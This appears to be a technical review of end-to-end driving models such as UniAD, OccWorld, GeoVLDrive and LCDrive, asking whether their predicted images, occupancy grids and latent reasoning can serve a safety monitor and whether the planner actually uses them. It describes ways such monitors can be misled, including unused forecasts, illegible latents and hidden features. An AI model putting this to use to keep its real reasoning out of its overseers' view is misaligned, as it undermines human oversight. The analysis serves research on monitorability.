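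The noise changed the robots' actions by less than 1% and had no substantial effect on how often they succeeded. Reversing the order lowered success rates by 6 to 11 percentage points on familiar tasks and by 24 to 32 points on a benchmark with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts. The predicted video therefore influenced the robots mainly through the order of events and hardly at all through the details of each frame.

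This result would be a problem for monitoring a car through its predicted images. A person checking those images looks at details such as whether the van is over the line or a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, and blurring such details left these robots' behaviour almost unchanged. FSDrive also generates only one future frame, so it has no sequence to reverse. But half-strength noise leaves part of the picture intact and doesn't replace it with a believable different scene. Noise might have little effect on a policy that would still react to a clean image in which the obstacle has moved.

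*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) looked inside the network of another robot model instead. The researchers isolated the part of the predicted future that the robot's own state and action could not explain, then erased it from the cached image features that the action network reads, a few layers at a time. At every depth, this changed the actions about as little as erasing a random set of features of the same size, so the prediction was present in that model but mostly unused.

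FSDrive's source code is public, so a researcher could apply the editing test for Alpamayo's text to FSDrive's predicted image. They would replace the image codes that cover the van with codes for empty road and, as a control, change the same number of codes in the sky. If the path changes after the van edit but not after the sky edit, it depends at least partly on what the predicted image shows.

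A planner can be good even if it doesn't use its predictions. *ForeDrive* (2026) describes a driving model that passes features of the current images straight to the planner but admits predicted features only through a learned gate, because current observations are more reliable. This is sensible, since a car shouldn't brake for a predicted van when its cameras show an empty lane. But a monitor that reads the prediction may then be checking something that had little effect on the plan.

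### What fits into 128 by 192 pixels

Even if the frame does guide the path, a reader still has to be able to make out what is in it. FSDrive's frames are 128 pixels high and 192 wide, so they have less than 2% as many pixels as a nuScenes camera image.

The front camera in nuScenes has a nominal horizontal field of view of 70 degrees. Half the frame's width is 96 pixels, which gives a focal length of 96 / tan 35°, or about 137 pixels. The size of an object in the frame is then

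size in pixels = 137 × size in metres / distance in metres

| Object | Distance | Width × height in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Van, 2 m wide and 2.2 m tall | 15 m | 18 × 20 pixels |
| The same van | 40 m | 7 × 8 pixels |
| Pedestrian, 0.5 m wide and 1.75 m tall | 15 m | 5 × 16 pixels |
| The same pedestrian | 40 m | 2 × 6 pixels |
| Traffic light, 0.3 m wide and 0.9 m tall | 40 m | 1 × 3 pixels |

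The lens and the way the developers resize the images could add a pixel or two. A nearby van is easy to recognize, but a pedestrian 40 metres away, a distance the car covers in 2.4 seconds at 60 km/h, is a smudge. The colour of a traffic light, which a text trace can state in a word, is shown by a single pixel.

The image coder makes this worse. In a public version of MoVQGAN from the developer group ai-forever, each image becomes a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each with 16,384 possible values, or 14 bits. If the input is 256 by 256 pixels, each code covers 8 by 8 pixels. If FSDrive uses the same reduction, its frame is a grid of 16 by 24, or 384 codes. One code could then cover the whole pedestrian and over two metres of road or pavement around him. The entire frame would come to 672 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of text. The decoder fills in the rest based on what such patches usually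 look like, so a sharp figure in the picture may come more from the decoder than from the driving model.

Distance is also hard to read from the frame. On a flat road, with the camera 1.5 metres above the ground, the feet of someone 40 metres away appear about five rows of pixels below the horizon. Moving them by one row changes the implied distance by roughly eight metres. At 15 metres, the same shift changes it by about one metre. A program that measures gaps in the frame could therefore be useful close to the car, but not at the range where early braking matters.

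The red lane lines and boxes help with monitoring because software can find a bright outline more easily than a six-pixel figure. Each box also marks where the model predicts an object, which a monitor can compare with radar. But the outline around a distant pedestrian may cover most of the person.

To keep the model fast, Zeng and colleagues left the side and rear views to future work. With a 70-degree view, a vehicle in the next lane, 3.5 metres to the side, leaves the frame once it is less than about five metres ahead of the camera. The van in the running example would be visible while it is beside the gap in front of the car. If it were alongside the car, or coming up from behind during a lane change, it would be outside the frame, and the frame would look normal.

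A predicted frame has an advantage over a sentence because software can soon check it against the real scene. When the predicted moment arrives, the software can compare the van's position in the frame with its position in the front camera's view. The comparison comes too late to stop that plan, and the views will differ if the car has not moved as predicted. But several wrong frames in a row would be a good reason to slow down or hand over control. Software can also score a frame before the car moves, as Drive-WM does with the futures it predicts.

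### A picture costs hundreds of tokens

A frame of 384 codes is about 24 times as long as a typical 16-token Alpamayo sentence. At 15 milliseconds a token, the rate in the earlier worked example, the car would take 5.9 seconds to generate a new path and would travel nearly 100 metres in that time.

The frame may take less time to generate than a long text trace. *CAR-VLA* (2026) reports timings for a driving model that reasons at length only in difficult scenes. With full reasoning, it generates 743 tokens, 505 of them for the reasoning, in 3.47 seconds. Without reasoning, it generates 234 tokens in 1.47 seconds. Each extra token therefore takes about 4 milliseconds. At that rate, a frame of 384 codes would add around 1.5 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the text reasoning. Six cameras instead of one would need 2,304 codes and about nine seconds.

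Shang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *DynVLA*, measured the delay. A model that reasoned through a predicted image took 2.29 seconds per plan on an H800, a data-centre chip, and had a PDMS of 86.3. They attribute this to the redundancy of images. To draw the next frame, a model has to learn to generate façades, trees and road texture accurately, which takes training effort even though these details are irrelevant to the path.

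### Planners since FSDrive

One response to these problems, *ExploreVLA* (2026), keeps the camera frames and adds depth. Its model outputs a path and several future colour images, each with a depth map that gives the distance to every point in the picture. If the predicted depths are accurate, these maps would remove much of the eight-metre ambiguity for a monitor.

*X-Mind* (2026), from the carmaker XPeng, describes a model that predicts twelve future frames of a simple sketch seen from above, instead of camera images. Coloured rectangles stand for vehicles, and lines mark lanes and road edges. A panel in one corner shows the traffic light, and a bar in another shows the car's speed, with any excess over the limit in red. A purpose-built encoder compresses all twelve frames into 96 tokens.

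The model also avoids generating those tokens one by one. XPeng divided the layers of the language model into five blocks. The sketch enters the first block as random noise, and each block removes some of it, so that the picture is finished by the end of a single pass. With z_k for the sketch before block k, v_k for the correction that the block computes, and t_k for a fixed schedule running from 0 to 1, each step is

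z_{k+1} = z_k + (t_{k+1} − t_k) × v_k

This takes 1.1 times as long as running the model with no sketch. Predicting future image features instead added 3,584 tokens and took 22 times as long. XPeng compared the versions on its own recordings, splitting the average error over six seconds into a sideways part and a part along the road:

| What the model predicts besides the path | Sideways error | Error along the road |
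|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.240 m | 1.298 m |
| Future image features | 0.200 m | 1.246 m |
| Sketch of the present | 0.187 m | 1.213 m |
| Sketch of one future frame | 0.184 m | 1.212 m |
| Sketch of twelve future frames | 0.177 m | 1.185 m |

In XPeng's own results, a sketch of the present gives 84% of the sideways improvement and 75% of the improvement along the road, although XPeng concludes that the advantage comes from predicting the future. Sketching a single future moment instead, which is all FSDrive predicts, gains less than three millimetres in one direction and one in the other. Predicting twelve frames does help more, which is consistent with the robots' sensitivity to the order of events. But much of the benefit may come simply from making the model lay out the lanes, vehicles and signals that are already visible. These results are open-loop and come from private data.

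The sketch is more useful to a human reader than a small photograph because the traffic light has its own panel instead of one pixel, and the view covers the sides and rear of the car. But driving accuracy gives developers little reason to keep the sketch legible. XPeng also tried making it in one step rather than five, which left the layouts blurred or fading over time and gave an FID of 67.3, compared with 9.6 for the sharp version. The blurred version had an error of 0.178 metres sideways and 1.194 metres along the road, both within a centimetre of the sharp version's. Keeping the sketch legible took almost no extra time in this case, but when it does slow the model down, developers who look only at the path will be tempted to accept a blurred one.

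*CoT4AD* (2025) trains a model to predict future images as part of its reasoning. When driving, the model skips both the written steps and the images to save time. It computes the vectors that guide the planner directly from the camera input, so there is no predicted image to inspect.

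## OccWorld and its successors: reasoning through predicted occupancy

An occupancy forecast is a series of grids, one for each future moment, that mark which cells of the space around the car will be filled. In a three-dimensional grid, the cells are small boxes called voxels, and a filled voxel usually has a label, such as car, pedestrian or road surface. A flat grid leaves out height and shows the scene as a bird's-eye view (BEV).

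FSDrive's small camera image left distances vague because one row of pixels could cover eight metres of road. Grid cells are all the same size, so a program can measure the gap between the car and a van by counting the empty cells. The forecast can still be wrong, because a model that works from cameras has to estimate the van's distance before it can choose which cells to fill.

### OccWorld: from voxels to codes and back

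The model that Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OccWorld*, introduced predicts the grid and the car's own motion together. It starts from a 3D grid, which can be a labelled one from a dataset or one that another network has estimated from camera images. An encoder gives each voxel a short learned vector for its category, stacks the vectors of each vertical column, and shrinks the resulting top-down map to 50 by 50 positions. It then replaces the vector at each position with the nearest entry in a codebook of 512 learned patterns:

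z_ij = the code c that makes ‖ẑ_ij − c‖ smallest

Here ẑ_ij is the encoder's vector at row i and column j. A scene becomes 2,500 codes of nine bits each, or about 2.8 kilobytes.

OccWorld adds one more token for the car's position. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, takes in two seconds of these token sets and predicts the set for half a second later. It predicts all the codes of a frame at once, appends them to its input, and repeats this until it has predicted three seconds ahead. This takes six sequential steps for 15,000 codes, whereas FSDrive needs one step per code. One decoder turns the predicted codes back into voxels, and another turns the car's token into a displacement. OccWorld ran at 18 frames a second when given a ready-made grid and at 2.8 when starting from camera images.

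Forecasts are usually scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of cells filled in both the forecast and the recording, divided by the number filled in either. IoU penalizes misplacement heavily, so a forecast that puts a two-metre-wide van one metre too far to the side scores only 33%.

| Forecast | IoU at 1 s | IoU at 2 s | IoU at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the present labelled grid | 24.5% | 19.8% | 17.3% |
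| OccWorld, given labelled grids | 34.6% | 25.1% | 20.2% |
| OccWorld, given camera images | 18.9% | 16.3% | 14.4% |

When given the true present occupancy, OccWorld clearly outperforms a baseline that repeats the present scene unchanged when forecasting one second ahead, but its lead is less than three points at three seconds. Some of the error comes from the codes, since encoding and decoding the present grid without any forecasting gives an IoU of only 62%.

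Zheng and colleagues also tried a finer map of 100 by 100 codes. It reproduced the present more accurately (72%), but its forecasts were worse, and the average L2 error of the planned path rose from 1.17 to 1.36 metres. As with X-Mind's blurred sketches, the version that was best for a reader was not the best for driving. They suggest that finer codes capture less of the high-level structure that makes a future predictable.

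### A collision check, cell by cell

Suppose the car is moving at 8 metres a second (29 km/h) and a slower van ahead is drifting into its lane from the left. The grid has square cells two metres wide. Column A is the left lane and column B is the car's lane. Row 1 covers the first two metres in front of the car's present position, row 2 the next two, and so on. Both vehicles are two metres wide and four metres long, so each fills two cells when it lines up with the grid.

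| Time | Cells the car would cover | Cells forecast as filled by the van | Cells in both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | B3, B4 | A8, A9 | None |
| 2 s | B7, B8 | A10, A11, B10, B11 | None |
| 3 s | B11, B12 | B12, B13 | B12 |

At two seconds the van straddles the lane line, so it fills cells in both columns. At three seconds both vehicles would occupy B12, so the check rejects the path. If the car brakes instead, it covers B6 and B7 at two seconds and B8 and B9 at three. The lists then never overlap, and four metres remain between the bumpers.

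The check has to compare cells at the same moment. B11 is in the van's list at two seconds and in the car's at three, which is harmless if the van has left by then. The interval between checks also matters, because at these speeds the bumpers would meet after 2.5 seconds, but a check once a second would find the overlap only at three seconds.

A monitor can run this test in a fraction of a millisecond, without using a language model or interpreting text. If the test fails, the monitor can report which cell caused the failure, and a radar can check that spot.

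### UniAD: pushing the path away from filled cells

UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced before OccWorld, uses a soft version of this check while it drives. It converts its camera views into BEV features, a top-down map with a learned vector for each position. From these it tracks other road users, maps the lanes, and predicts a flat occupancy grid of 200 by 200 cells, each 0.512 metres wide. A planner proposes a path, and an optimiser then looks for a nearby path τ with the lowest cost:

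cost(τ) = λ_coord × ‖τ − τ̂‖ + λ_obs × Σ_t D(τ_t, O_t)

D(τ_t, O_t) = Σ (1 / (σ√(2π))) × exp(−r² / (2σ²))

In the first line, τ̂ is the planner's proposal and O_t is the predicted grid at time t. The first term keeps the path close to the proposal. The second penalizes every filled cell near the path, where r is the distance from the cell to the path's position at that time. Hu and colleagues set λ_coord to 1, λ_obs to 5 and σ to 1, and ignore cells more than 5 units away. If those units are metres, a single filled cell adds 2.0 to the cost when the path runs through it, 1.2 at one metre and 0.3 at two. A path can therefore still cross a filled cell if avoiding it would take the car too far from the proposal.

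The optimiser runs only when the model drives, not during training, so switching it off shows how the grid affects the path.

| | L2 error at 1, 2 and 3 s | Collision rate at 1, 2 and 3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Without the occupancy step | 0.44, 1.02, 1.76 m | 0.30, 0.51, 1.39% |
| With the occupancy step | 0.54, 1.09, 1.81 m | 0.13, 0.42, 1.05% |

The step moved the path 5 to 10 centimetres further from the human driver's on average and reduced collisions at every horizon. At three seconds, the reduction is about 20 of nuScenes' 6,019 validation samples. This is better evidence that a readable forecast affects driving than any available for Alpamayo's text or FSDrive's image. But it tests the whole step, so it doesn't show how the path would respond to one wrong cell. The grid also covers only the first two seconds of a three-second path.

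UniAD's predicted grid has an IoU of 63.4% within a 30-metre square around the car and 40.2% over a wider area. For version 2.0, OpenDriveLab's *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving (UniAD)* page lists an IoU of 64.0% and an average collision rate of 0.29%.

The proposal τ̂ comes from the BEV features and does not pass through the grid. In one scene in their supplementary material, Hu and colleagues show that the tracker missed two vehicles, one of them approaching a junction at speed, while the planner's attention focused strongly on both. They reasonably present this as a sign of robustness, but it makes the planner harder to monitor. UniAD computes its grid by combining the features of each tracked object with those of the scene, so a vehicle that the tracker misses cannot appear in the grid, and the planner may brake for something that the readable output omits.

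### Drive-OccWorld: forecasts that depend on the car's action

A driving model's forecast should depend on what its own car does, since another driver who sees the car speed up may decide not to pull out. *Driving in the Occupancy World* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives its model, Drive-OccWorld, the car's action as an input. The action can be a speed, a steering angle, a displacement or a command such as "turn left". From this and past bird's-eye-view (BEV) features, the forecasting network predicts the BEV features half a second later. Output layers convert these into a 3D grid and a flow map, which has an arrow from each filled voxel to where the centre of its object was one step earlier. A monitor can use the arrows to follow an object from frame to frame instead of having to infer which filled voxels belong together.

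The planner then samples candidate paths and adds up three penalties for each. The first is for overlapping with other road users or coming too close to them, and the second is for leaving the drivable area. A small network computes the third from the BEV features. This third penalty can be drawn as a heat map, but the map doesn't show why a location gets a high penalty. The planner picks the path with the lowest total and uses it as the action for the next forecast.

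All candidates at a given step share one forecast, based on the motion chosen so far, so the forecast can't show the van's driver giving way to one candidate but not another. Developers can feed in different actions by hand to generate different futures, but each training recording contains only one outcome. If the human driver never swerved, the recording has no outcome to compare with the forecast for a swerve.

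After Drive-OccWorld chooses a path, another network refines it using the BEV features. This step does not require the final path to avoid the filled cells, so a monitor should run the cell check on the final path, not the chosen one. In a test over 1.5 seconds, removing the refinement raised the average collision rate from 0.09% to 0.20% and the L2 error from 0.28 to 0.37 metres. Removing the drivable-area cost raised collisions only to 0.11%. These collision differences amount to a few samples, but the L2 result suggests that the hidden features give the planner information that the grid costs do not.

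On the same nuScenes measures, the three models compare as follows:

| Model | Input | Average L2 error | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 0.31% |
| OccWorld | Labelled grids | 1.17 m | 0.60% |
| OccWorld | Cameras | 1.40 m | 0.87% |
| Drive-OccWorld | Cameras | 0.85 m | 0.29% |

Under the more lenient averaging rule, Drive-OccWorld's figures become 0.47 metres and 0.11%. None of these figures is evidence that forecasting occupancy makes a car safer. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) reports that a small network given only the car's own status, with no view of the road, matched leading models on both measures. Comparisons within one model, such as UniAD with and without the optimiser, are more informative.

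Forecasting scores also depend on which voxels the labels count as occupied. Drive-OccWorld has an IoU of 36.3% over two seconds when the labels fill the entire box around each moving object. When they mark only the voxels the object occupies, the score falls to 12.0%. The box version is adequate for keeping a safe distance, but checking whether a lorry's open door sticks out into the lane requires the finer version, which is much less reliable.

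The model is also slow. With three input frames, its components took about 650 milliseconds in total on a workstation graphics card, mostly to encode the images.

In *Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning via Implicit Residual World Models*, Mei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts only how the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features change from one moment to the next, since most of a street stays where it is. They compared several ways of connecting the forecast to the planner and found that the predicted features (the implicit future state) substantially improved planning, which makes the occupancy grid a by-product for human readers.

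### GeoVLDrive: geometry in latent states

GeoVLDrive takes that further. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoVLDrive*, describe the model, which comes from the carmaker Xiaomi and two universities. It combines a two-billion-parameter vision-language model with a separate network that specializes in 3D geometry, and takes in four frames from one front camera. Between the images and the path it computes 140 latent states in three groups:

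| Group | States | What they encode |
|---|---|---|
| Future geometry | 128 | Distance to each visible surface, at four moments up to 2 s ahead |
| Key-agent motion | 10 | Type, present position and eight future positions of one road user, up to 4 s ahead |
| High-level action | 2 | Speed and steering decisions, such as "decelerate" and "keep lane" |

The motion states can use the geometry states, and the action states can use both, but not the other way round. The model computes all of them in a single pass and writes no text while driving. Another network, the action expert, then generates 64 candidate paths and scores them.

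A car could decode these states while driving, since it computes them in every cycle and the decoders already exist from training. Huang and colleagues ran the decoders on 18,179 held-out validation scenes. Decoding would add some computing time, but the planner would not have to wait for it.

Unlike an occupancy grid, the geometry decoder's depth maps don't reliably give absolute distances, because training compares only their proportions with the recording. For the evaluation, Huang and colleagues rescaled each predicted map so that its average matched the recorded one. The typical error was then 6%, or about 2.5 metres at a distance of 40. A car on the road can't do this rescaling because it has no recording of the next two seconds. Its decoded map could show that a van will be half as far away as a lorry, but not that the van will be 15 metres away. A radar reading could set the scale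 for the present, but training normalizes each future moment separately, so the same scale might not hold two seconds ahead.

The key agent's positions are in metres, so the cell check could use them directly. Their error averaged 0.12 metres overall and 0.17 metres at four seconds. The decoded speed and steering decisions were both right in 90.1% of scenes. But the model describes at most one road user, and in 72% of the validation scenes the correct answer was "none". Annotators chose the key agent partly because it helped explain what the driver did next, so the labels have some of the same hindsight problem as the text traces. "None" also doesn't mean the road is clear, because the car may be stopping for a light.

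GeoVLDrive's vision-language part often misses cut-ins like the van's. On a set of questions about moving objects, it was right 91.0% of the time overall but recognized only 40.0% of cut-ins. A comparison model without the added geometry recognized none. Cut-ins and vehicles leaving the lane together made up 0.19% of the motion questions, so the model had little chance to learn them.

GeoVLDrive scores 91.8 PDMS on NAVSIM, compared with 85.1 for FSDrive. Without the latent groups or the added geometry, the same planner scored 90.1. Adding the geometry states raised this to 90.5, key-agent motion to 90.7, and the high-level action to 91.0. Feeding 3D features into the vision-language model added the remaining 0.8. With this last change, the route-progress score rose by 2.1 points and the collision-avoidance score fell by 0.3.

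Huang and colleagues block the planner's training signal from reaching the vision-language model, which should make the model's latent states easier to read. Those states learn to match geometry, motion and decisions, and the planner's training can't gradually change what they encode. The action expert revises its own copies, though. Extra training targets keep the revised motion and action states close to their labels, but the revised geometry states have no such target. A decoded depth map therefore shows what the action expert received, which may differ from what it ended up using.

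The vision-language model can also describe the scene in text on request. Huang and colleagues note that the distance given in this text can differ from the one decoded from the motion states. A monitor could flag a large difference, but it could not determine which distance, if either, influenced the planned path.

### Which forecasts the planner uses

A readable forecast is worth more to a monitor if the path depends on it, and the four models differ in this.

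| Model | Readable forecast | What the planner takes in |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Flat grid, 2 s | The grid, and BEV features |
| Drive-OccWorld | 3D grid and flow, 2 s | The grid for the first choice, BEV features for the final path |
| OccWorld | 3D grid, 3 s | Codes, before decoding |
| GeoVLDrive | Depth maps, 2 s; one road user, 4 s | Latent states, before decoding, and current scene features |

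In UniAD, predicted occupancy affects the planned path by design, because the optimiser's cost function includes the occupied cells. OccWorld's decoded grid does not affect the path. The codes it is decoded from might, because each predicted frame becomes input for the next step. However, the model outputs the first half-second of motion at the same time as the first predicted frame, so that motion cannot depend on the frame. Tang and colleagues argue that a realistic forecast may still lack what is needed for safe control, and that it should be judged by whether it causes better decisions.

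Published tests of these models switch whole components on or off, or compare separately trained versions. None seems to edit particular cells and measure the effect on the path. Such a test would be easy to run on Drive-OccWorld. A researcher would empty the van's cells in the predicted grid, leave the BEV features unchanged, and compare the paths before and after refinement. If the first path moves into the van's space and the refined path moves back out, the refinement is relying on the hidden BEV features to avoid the van. For OccWorld, a researcher could replace the van's codes in the first predicted frame with codes for empty road and see whether the car's later movements change.

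### What a grid leaves out

An occupancy grid of a junction looks the same whether the light is red or green, so a path straight across passes the cell check even when it would run a red light. The grid also leaves out signs, right of way and a police officer's hand signals. X-Mind's sketch had a separate panel for the traffic light, and an occupancy monitor would need something similar or a text trace alongside the grid.

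The predicted grid also doesn't show why the car acted as it did. If the car slows down and the grid shows both a van drifting in and a lorry ahead, a reader can't tell which one mattered. Rerunning UniAD's optimiser without the van's cells would show how much the van contributed to the optimiser's adjustment, but not how much it contributed to the original proposal.

Space that the sensors cannot see is a more dangerous gap. The car's cameras cannot see the area in front of the lorry, but a grid that allows only "filled" or "free" must still mark it as one or the other. Zheng and colleagues point out that OccWorld sometimes completes the road surface more sensibly than the labels do. That is impressive as a forecast, but guessed road looks the same as observed road in the output. They also report that OccWorld fails to predict new vehicles entering the scene. A monitor should therefore treat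 an empty cell behind an obstacle as unknown, and a good grid would mark it that way.

Uncertain futures cause a similar problem. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the van cuts in and a 60% chance that it stays in its lane. In the worked example, B12 would then have a probability of 0.4 at three seconds. Software that counts a cell as filled above 0.5 would mark B12 free and accept the dangerous path. A lower threshold would catch the van but produce more false alarms. A monitor also can't treat neighbouring cells as independent. If B12 and B13 each have a probability of 0.4, doing so gives a 64% chance that at least one is filled, but both depend on the same van, so the true figure is still 40%. It would be better to output a separate grid for each future, along with its probability. *ShoWorld*, a model from November 2026, is designed to produce multiple hypotheses of this kind.

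Small objects easily disappear from predicted occupancy. In a grid with UniAD's half-metre cells, a car covers about 34 cells and a pedestrian covers one or two. Missing the pedestrian barely lowers a model's IoU, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the model detects people. Each OccWorld code summarizes a four-by-four block of cells, which makes a single filled column even easier to lose.

Zheng and colleagues trained the camera-based part of OccWorld in three ways: with dense 3D labels, with sparse labelled points from a laser scanner, and with no 3D labels.

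| 3D labels for the camera network | Average forecast IoU | Average L2 error | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16.5% | 1.40 m | 0.87% |
| Sparse laser points | 8.3% | 1.52 m | 0.70% |
| None | 5.0% | 1.83 m | 2.02% |

*Semi-Supervised Vision-Centric 3D Occupancy World Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) is one attempt to use fewer labels. Switching OccWorld from dense to sparse labels halved the accuracy of its grid, but the L2 error of its planned path rose by only 12 centimetres and its collision rate was, if anything, lower. Someone looking only at the planning scores could not tell how much worse the grid had become.

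## LCDrive: reasoning through trial actions and latent outcomes

Tan, Chitta and colleagues introduced LCDrive, a model from NVIDIA and two universities, in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a review of the field, credits it with pioneering latent chain of thought in driving. Part of LCDrive's reasoning consists of trial paths that software can draw on a map. However, it has no decoder for its latent predictions, unlike GeoVLDrive, whose decoders turn latent states back into distances and positions.

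### Trying out five seconds of driving

LCDrive follows the design of Alpamayo-R1 and uses a language model with half a billion parameters. It takes in two front camera views, one wide and one telephoto, and the car's recent motion. It generates a 6.4-second path as a sequence of 64 action tokens, each covering the next tenth of a second. Each token comes from a vocabulary of 1,024 small movements and specifies how far the car moves forward and sideways and how much it turns. At 60 km/h, a typical token would stand for 1.7 metres forward with almost no turn.

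Before it commits to a path, the model tries out others in the same vocabulary. Suppose again that a van is drifting toward the gap between the car and a lorry. The model first generates ten action tokens, which propose one second of driving, such as keeping the same speed. A small network then takes the language model's internal state and outputs two vectors, the outcome tokens. They stand for where other road users will be during that second, as seen from a car that has carried out the proposal. The model adds them to its input and proposes the next second. After five rounds it has a branch:

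R = [A₀, W₁, A₁, W₂, A₂, W₃, A₃, W₄, A₄, W₅]

Each A is a block of ten action tokens, and each W is a pair of outcome tokens. After the first branch, the model goes back to the present and generates a second, with the first still in its input. Two branches of five rounds each come to 2 × 5 × (10 + 2) = 120 tokens. Another pair, W₀, comes before both branches and summarizes the traffic over the past second.

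The model takes the images, W₀ and both branches as input and generates the final path. The trace contains no scores for the branches and doesn't mark either as preferred. The proposals also stop at five seconds, so the reasoning doesn't cover the last 1.4 seconds of the final path.

During training, an encoder produces the vectors that the outcome tokens should match. It takes the position, heading, size and speed of up to 64 nearby road users at ten moments and compresses them into two vectors. Its inputs do not include lane lines, road edges, signs or traffic lights.

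### What the training rewards

A recorded drive contains the human driver's path but no trial paths. Tan and colleagues therefore had a frozen teacher model, which does not reason, generate two complete paths for each clip, and cut them into one-second blocks. For the outcome of each block, software placed the car where the proposal would have taken it, worked out where the recorded road users would be relative to that position, and ran the encoder on the result. LCDrive then learned to reproduce the whole sequence:

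L = Σ CE(A, Ã) + CE(a, a*) + λ × (‖W₀ − W̃₀‖² + Σ ‖W − W̃‖²)

CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives the target tokens a high probability. Ã stands for the teacher's proposals, a for the final path, a* for the human driver's path, and W̃ for the encoder's vectors. The weight λ is 0.1.

Only the car's own motion is counterfactual in the branches that Tan and colleagues call counterfactual futures. In the training targets for both branches, the van cuts in exactly as it did in the recording, even if the car speeds up to close the gap in one of them. The model therefore has no examples of a driver reacting to what the car does.

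If the van has a 40% chance of cutting in, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the weighted average of the vectors for the two futures. That average may not correspond to any scene that could happen.

Another problem is that the teacher finished each path before software cut it into blocks. The model learns a format in which it could respond to its own predictions, but no proposal in these examples changes because of a predicted outcome.

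Reinforcement learning could teach it to respond. In this stage the model makes eight attempts at each clip, each with its own branches and final path. The reward for an attempt is the negative of the final path's average displacement error (ADE):

reward = −ADE(final path, human path)

As with Alpamayo-R1, training makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. It reinforces all the action tokens in those attempts, including the proposals, whether or not the proposals helped.

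The reward does not measure collisions, the quality of the proposals or the accuracy of the outcome tokens. The published objective for this stage has no term that keeps the outcome tokens close to the encoder's vectors. Tan and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the earlier model, because training worked best without it. A monitor trained to read the trace before this stage might therefore misread it afterwards. The reward compares each path with a recording, as an open-loop test does, although Tan and colleagues call the stage closed-loop.

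### A narrow lead over text

Tan and colleagues tested the models on 23,758 clips, or 53 hours of driving, from a dataset that NVIDIA has released. They sampled six paths per clip and averaged the results. The text model is a version of Alpamayo-R1.

| | No reasoning | Text | LCDrive before reinforcement learning | LCDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 1.762 m | 1.650 m | 1.668 m | 1.626 m |
| Off the road within 2.5 s | 1.753% | 1.391% | 1.268% | 1.219% |
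| Off the road within 5 s | 5.279% | 3.005% | 3.536% | 3.292% |
| Collision within 2.5 s | 0.348% | 0.276% | 0.322% | 0.289% |
| Collision within 5 s | 2.207% | 0.905% | 1.591% | 0.836% |
| Corner distance | 0.986 m | 0.642 m | 0.904 m | 0.880 m |

LCDrive is clearly better than the model without reasoning, with a five-second collision rate lower by the equivalent of about 325 clips. Compared with the model that reasons in text, it does better on three of the six measures and worse on the other three. It has about 16 fewer collisions within five seconds but three more within 2.5 seconds. It leaves the road about 41 fewer times within 2.5 seconds but 68 more times within five. These figures are not good evidence that either of these two reasoning models is safer than the other.

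The corner distance is the average gap between the four corners of the car's outline on the predicted path and on the recorded one. That average can't be smaller than the gap between the centres, yet the table's corner distances are around half the ADE. The two rows must use different calculations, perhaps the best of the six paths for one and the average for the other. Text has a large lead on corner distance, but the lead is hard to interpret.

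After reinforcement learning with ADE as the reward, LCDrive's ADE was 2.4 centimetres lower than that of the text model, which did not receive this training. Before that stage, the text model's ADE was 1.8 centimetres lower than LCDrive's. According to the paper's abstract, reinforcement learning improves LCDrive more than a text-reasoning baseline, but the results include no text model trained that way.

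Tan and colleagues argue that the text model also had an advantage, because it learned from over 100 times as much driving as LCDrive. Its set of clips with written reasoning was about ten times the size of LCDrive's whole training set. By that argument, even matching the text model would be impressive for latent reasoning. However, the supplement to the later conference version (Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes LCDrive as starting from a pre-trained Alpamayo-R1 checkpoint without reasoning. If that checkpoint was trained on the same large collection, LCDrive got much of the same benefit.

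LCDrive also trained on clips with the same balance of scenarios as the test. That may explain why the text model's error in general driving was 1.434 metres, compared with 1.268 for the model without reasoning. LCDrive and the text model differ in so many ways that a two-centimetre gap between them can't be attributed to the form of their reasoning.

Nor is it clear how much of the gain over no reasoning comes from trying out actions. Tan and colleagues tested variants that received the true positions of other road users in place of predicted ones:

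| Variant | ADE |
|---|---|
| No information about other road users beyond the images | 1.762 m |
| True positions over the past second, no branches | 1.393 m |
| True positions throughout, with branches | 1.268 m |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 1.197 m |

Giving the model the recent positions of traffic reduced its error by 37 centimetres. Adding the branches reduced it by another 12.5 centimetres, even though in this variant their outcome tokens contained the real future. The evaluation lacks a comparison with a model that predicts W₀ and then drives without branches. That comparison would separate the benefit of rehearsing actions from the benefit of learning to locate traffic.

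### Behind text in nine scenarios of fifteen

The first version of the paper claims that LCDrive has lower error than the text model "in every scenario", but in the paper's own table the text model has lower error in nine of the fifteen categories. Those nine include following a lead vehicle and stopping for a vehicle, which the paper cites as LCDrive's largest gains. A revised version drops the claim and describes the results as mixed.

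| Scenario | No reasoning | Text | LCDrive | Variant with the true future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General driving | 1.268 m | 1.434 m | 1.166 m | 0.838 m |
| Speed control | 1.573 m | 2.037 m | 1.376 m | 1.675 m |
| Steering around a static obstacle | 1.575 m | 1.855 m | 1.387 m | 1.518 m |
| Merging | 2.215 m | 2.169 m | 2.089 m | 1.375 m |
| Obeying signs and lights | 1.627 m | 1.312 m | 1.431 m | 0.870 m |
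| Following a lead vehicle | 1.861 m | 1.455 m | 1.708 m | 1.112 m |
| Cut-in | 2.583 m | 1.884 m | 2.385 m | 1.220 m |

The last column is for the variant after reinforcement learning.

General driving makes up 30% of the clips, and each of the other fourteen categories makes up about 5%. The simple average over those fourteen is 1.776 metres for the text model and 1.779 for LCDrive. LCDrive's overall lead therefore comes from general driving, where the text model did worse than no reasoning.

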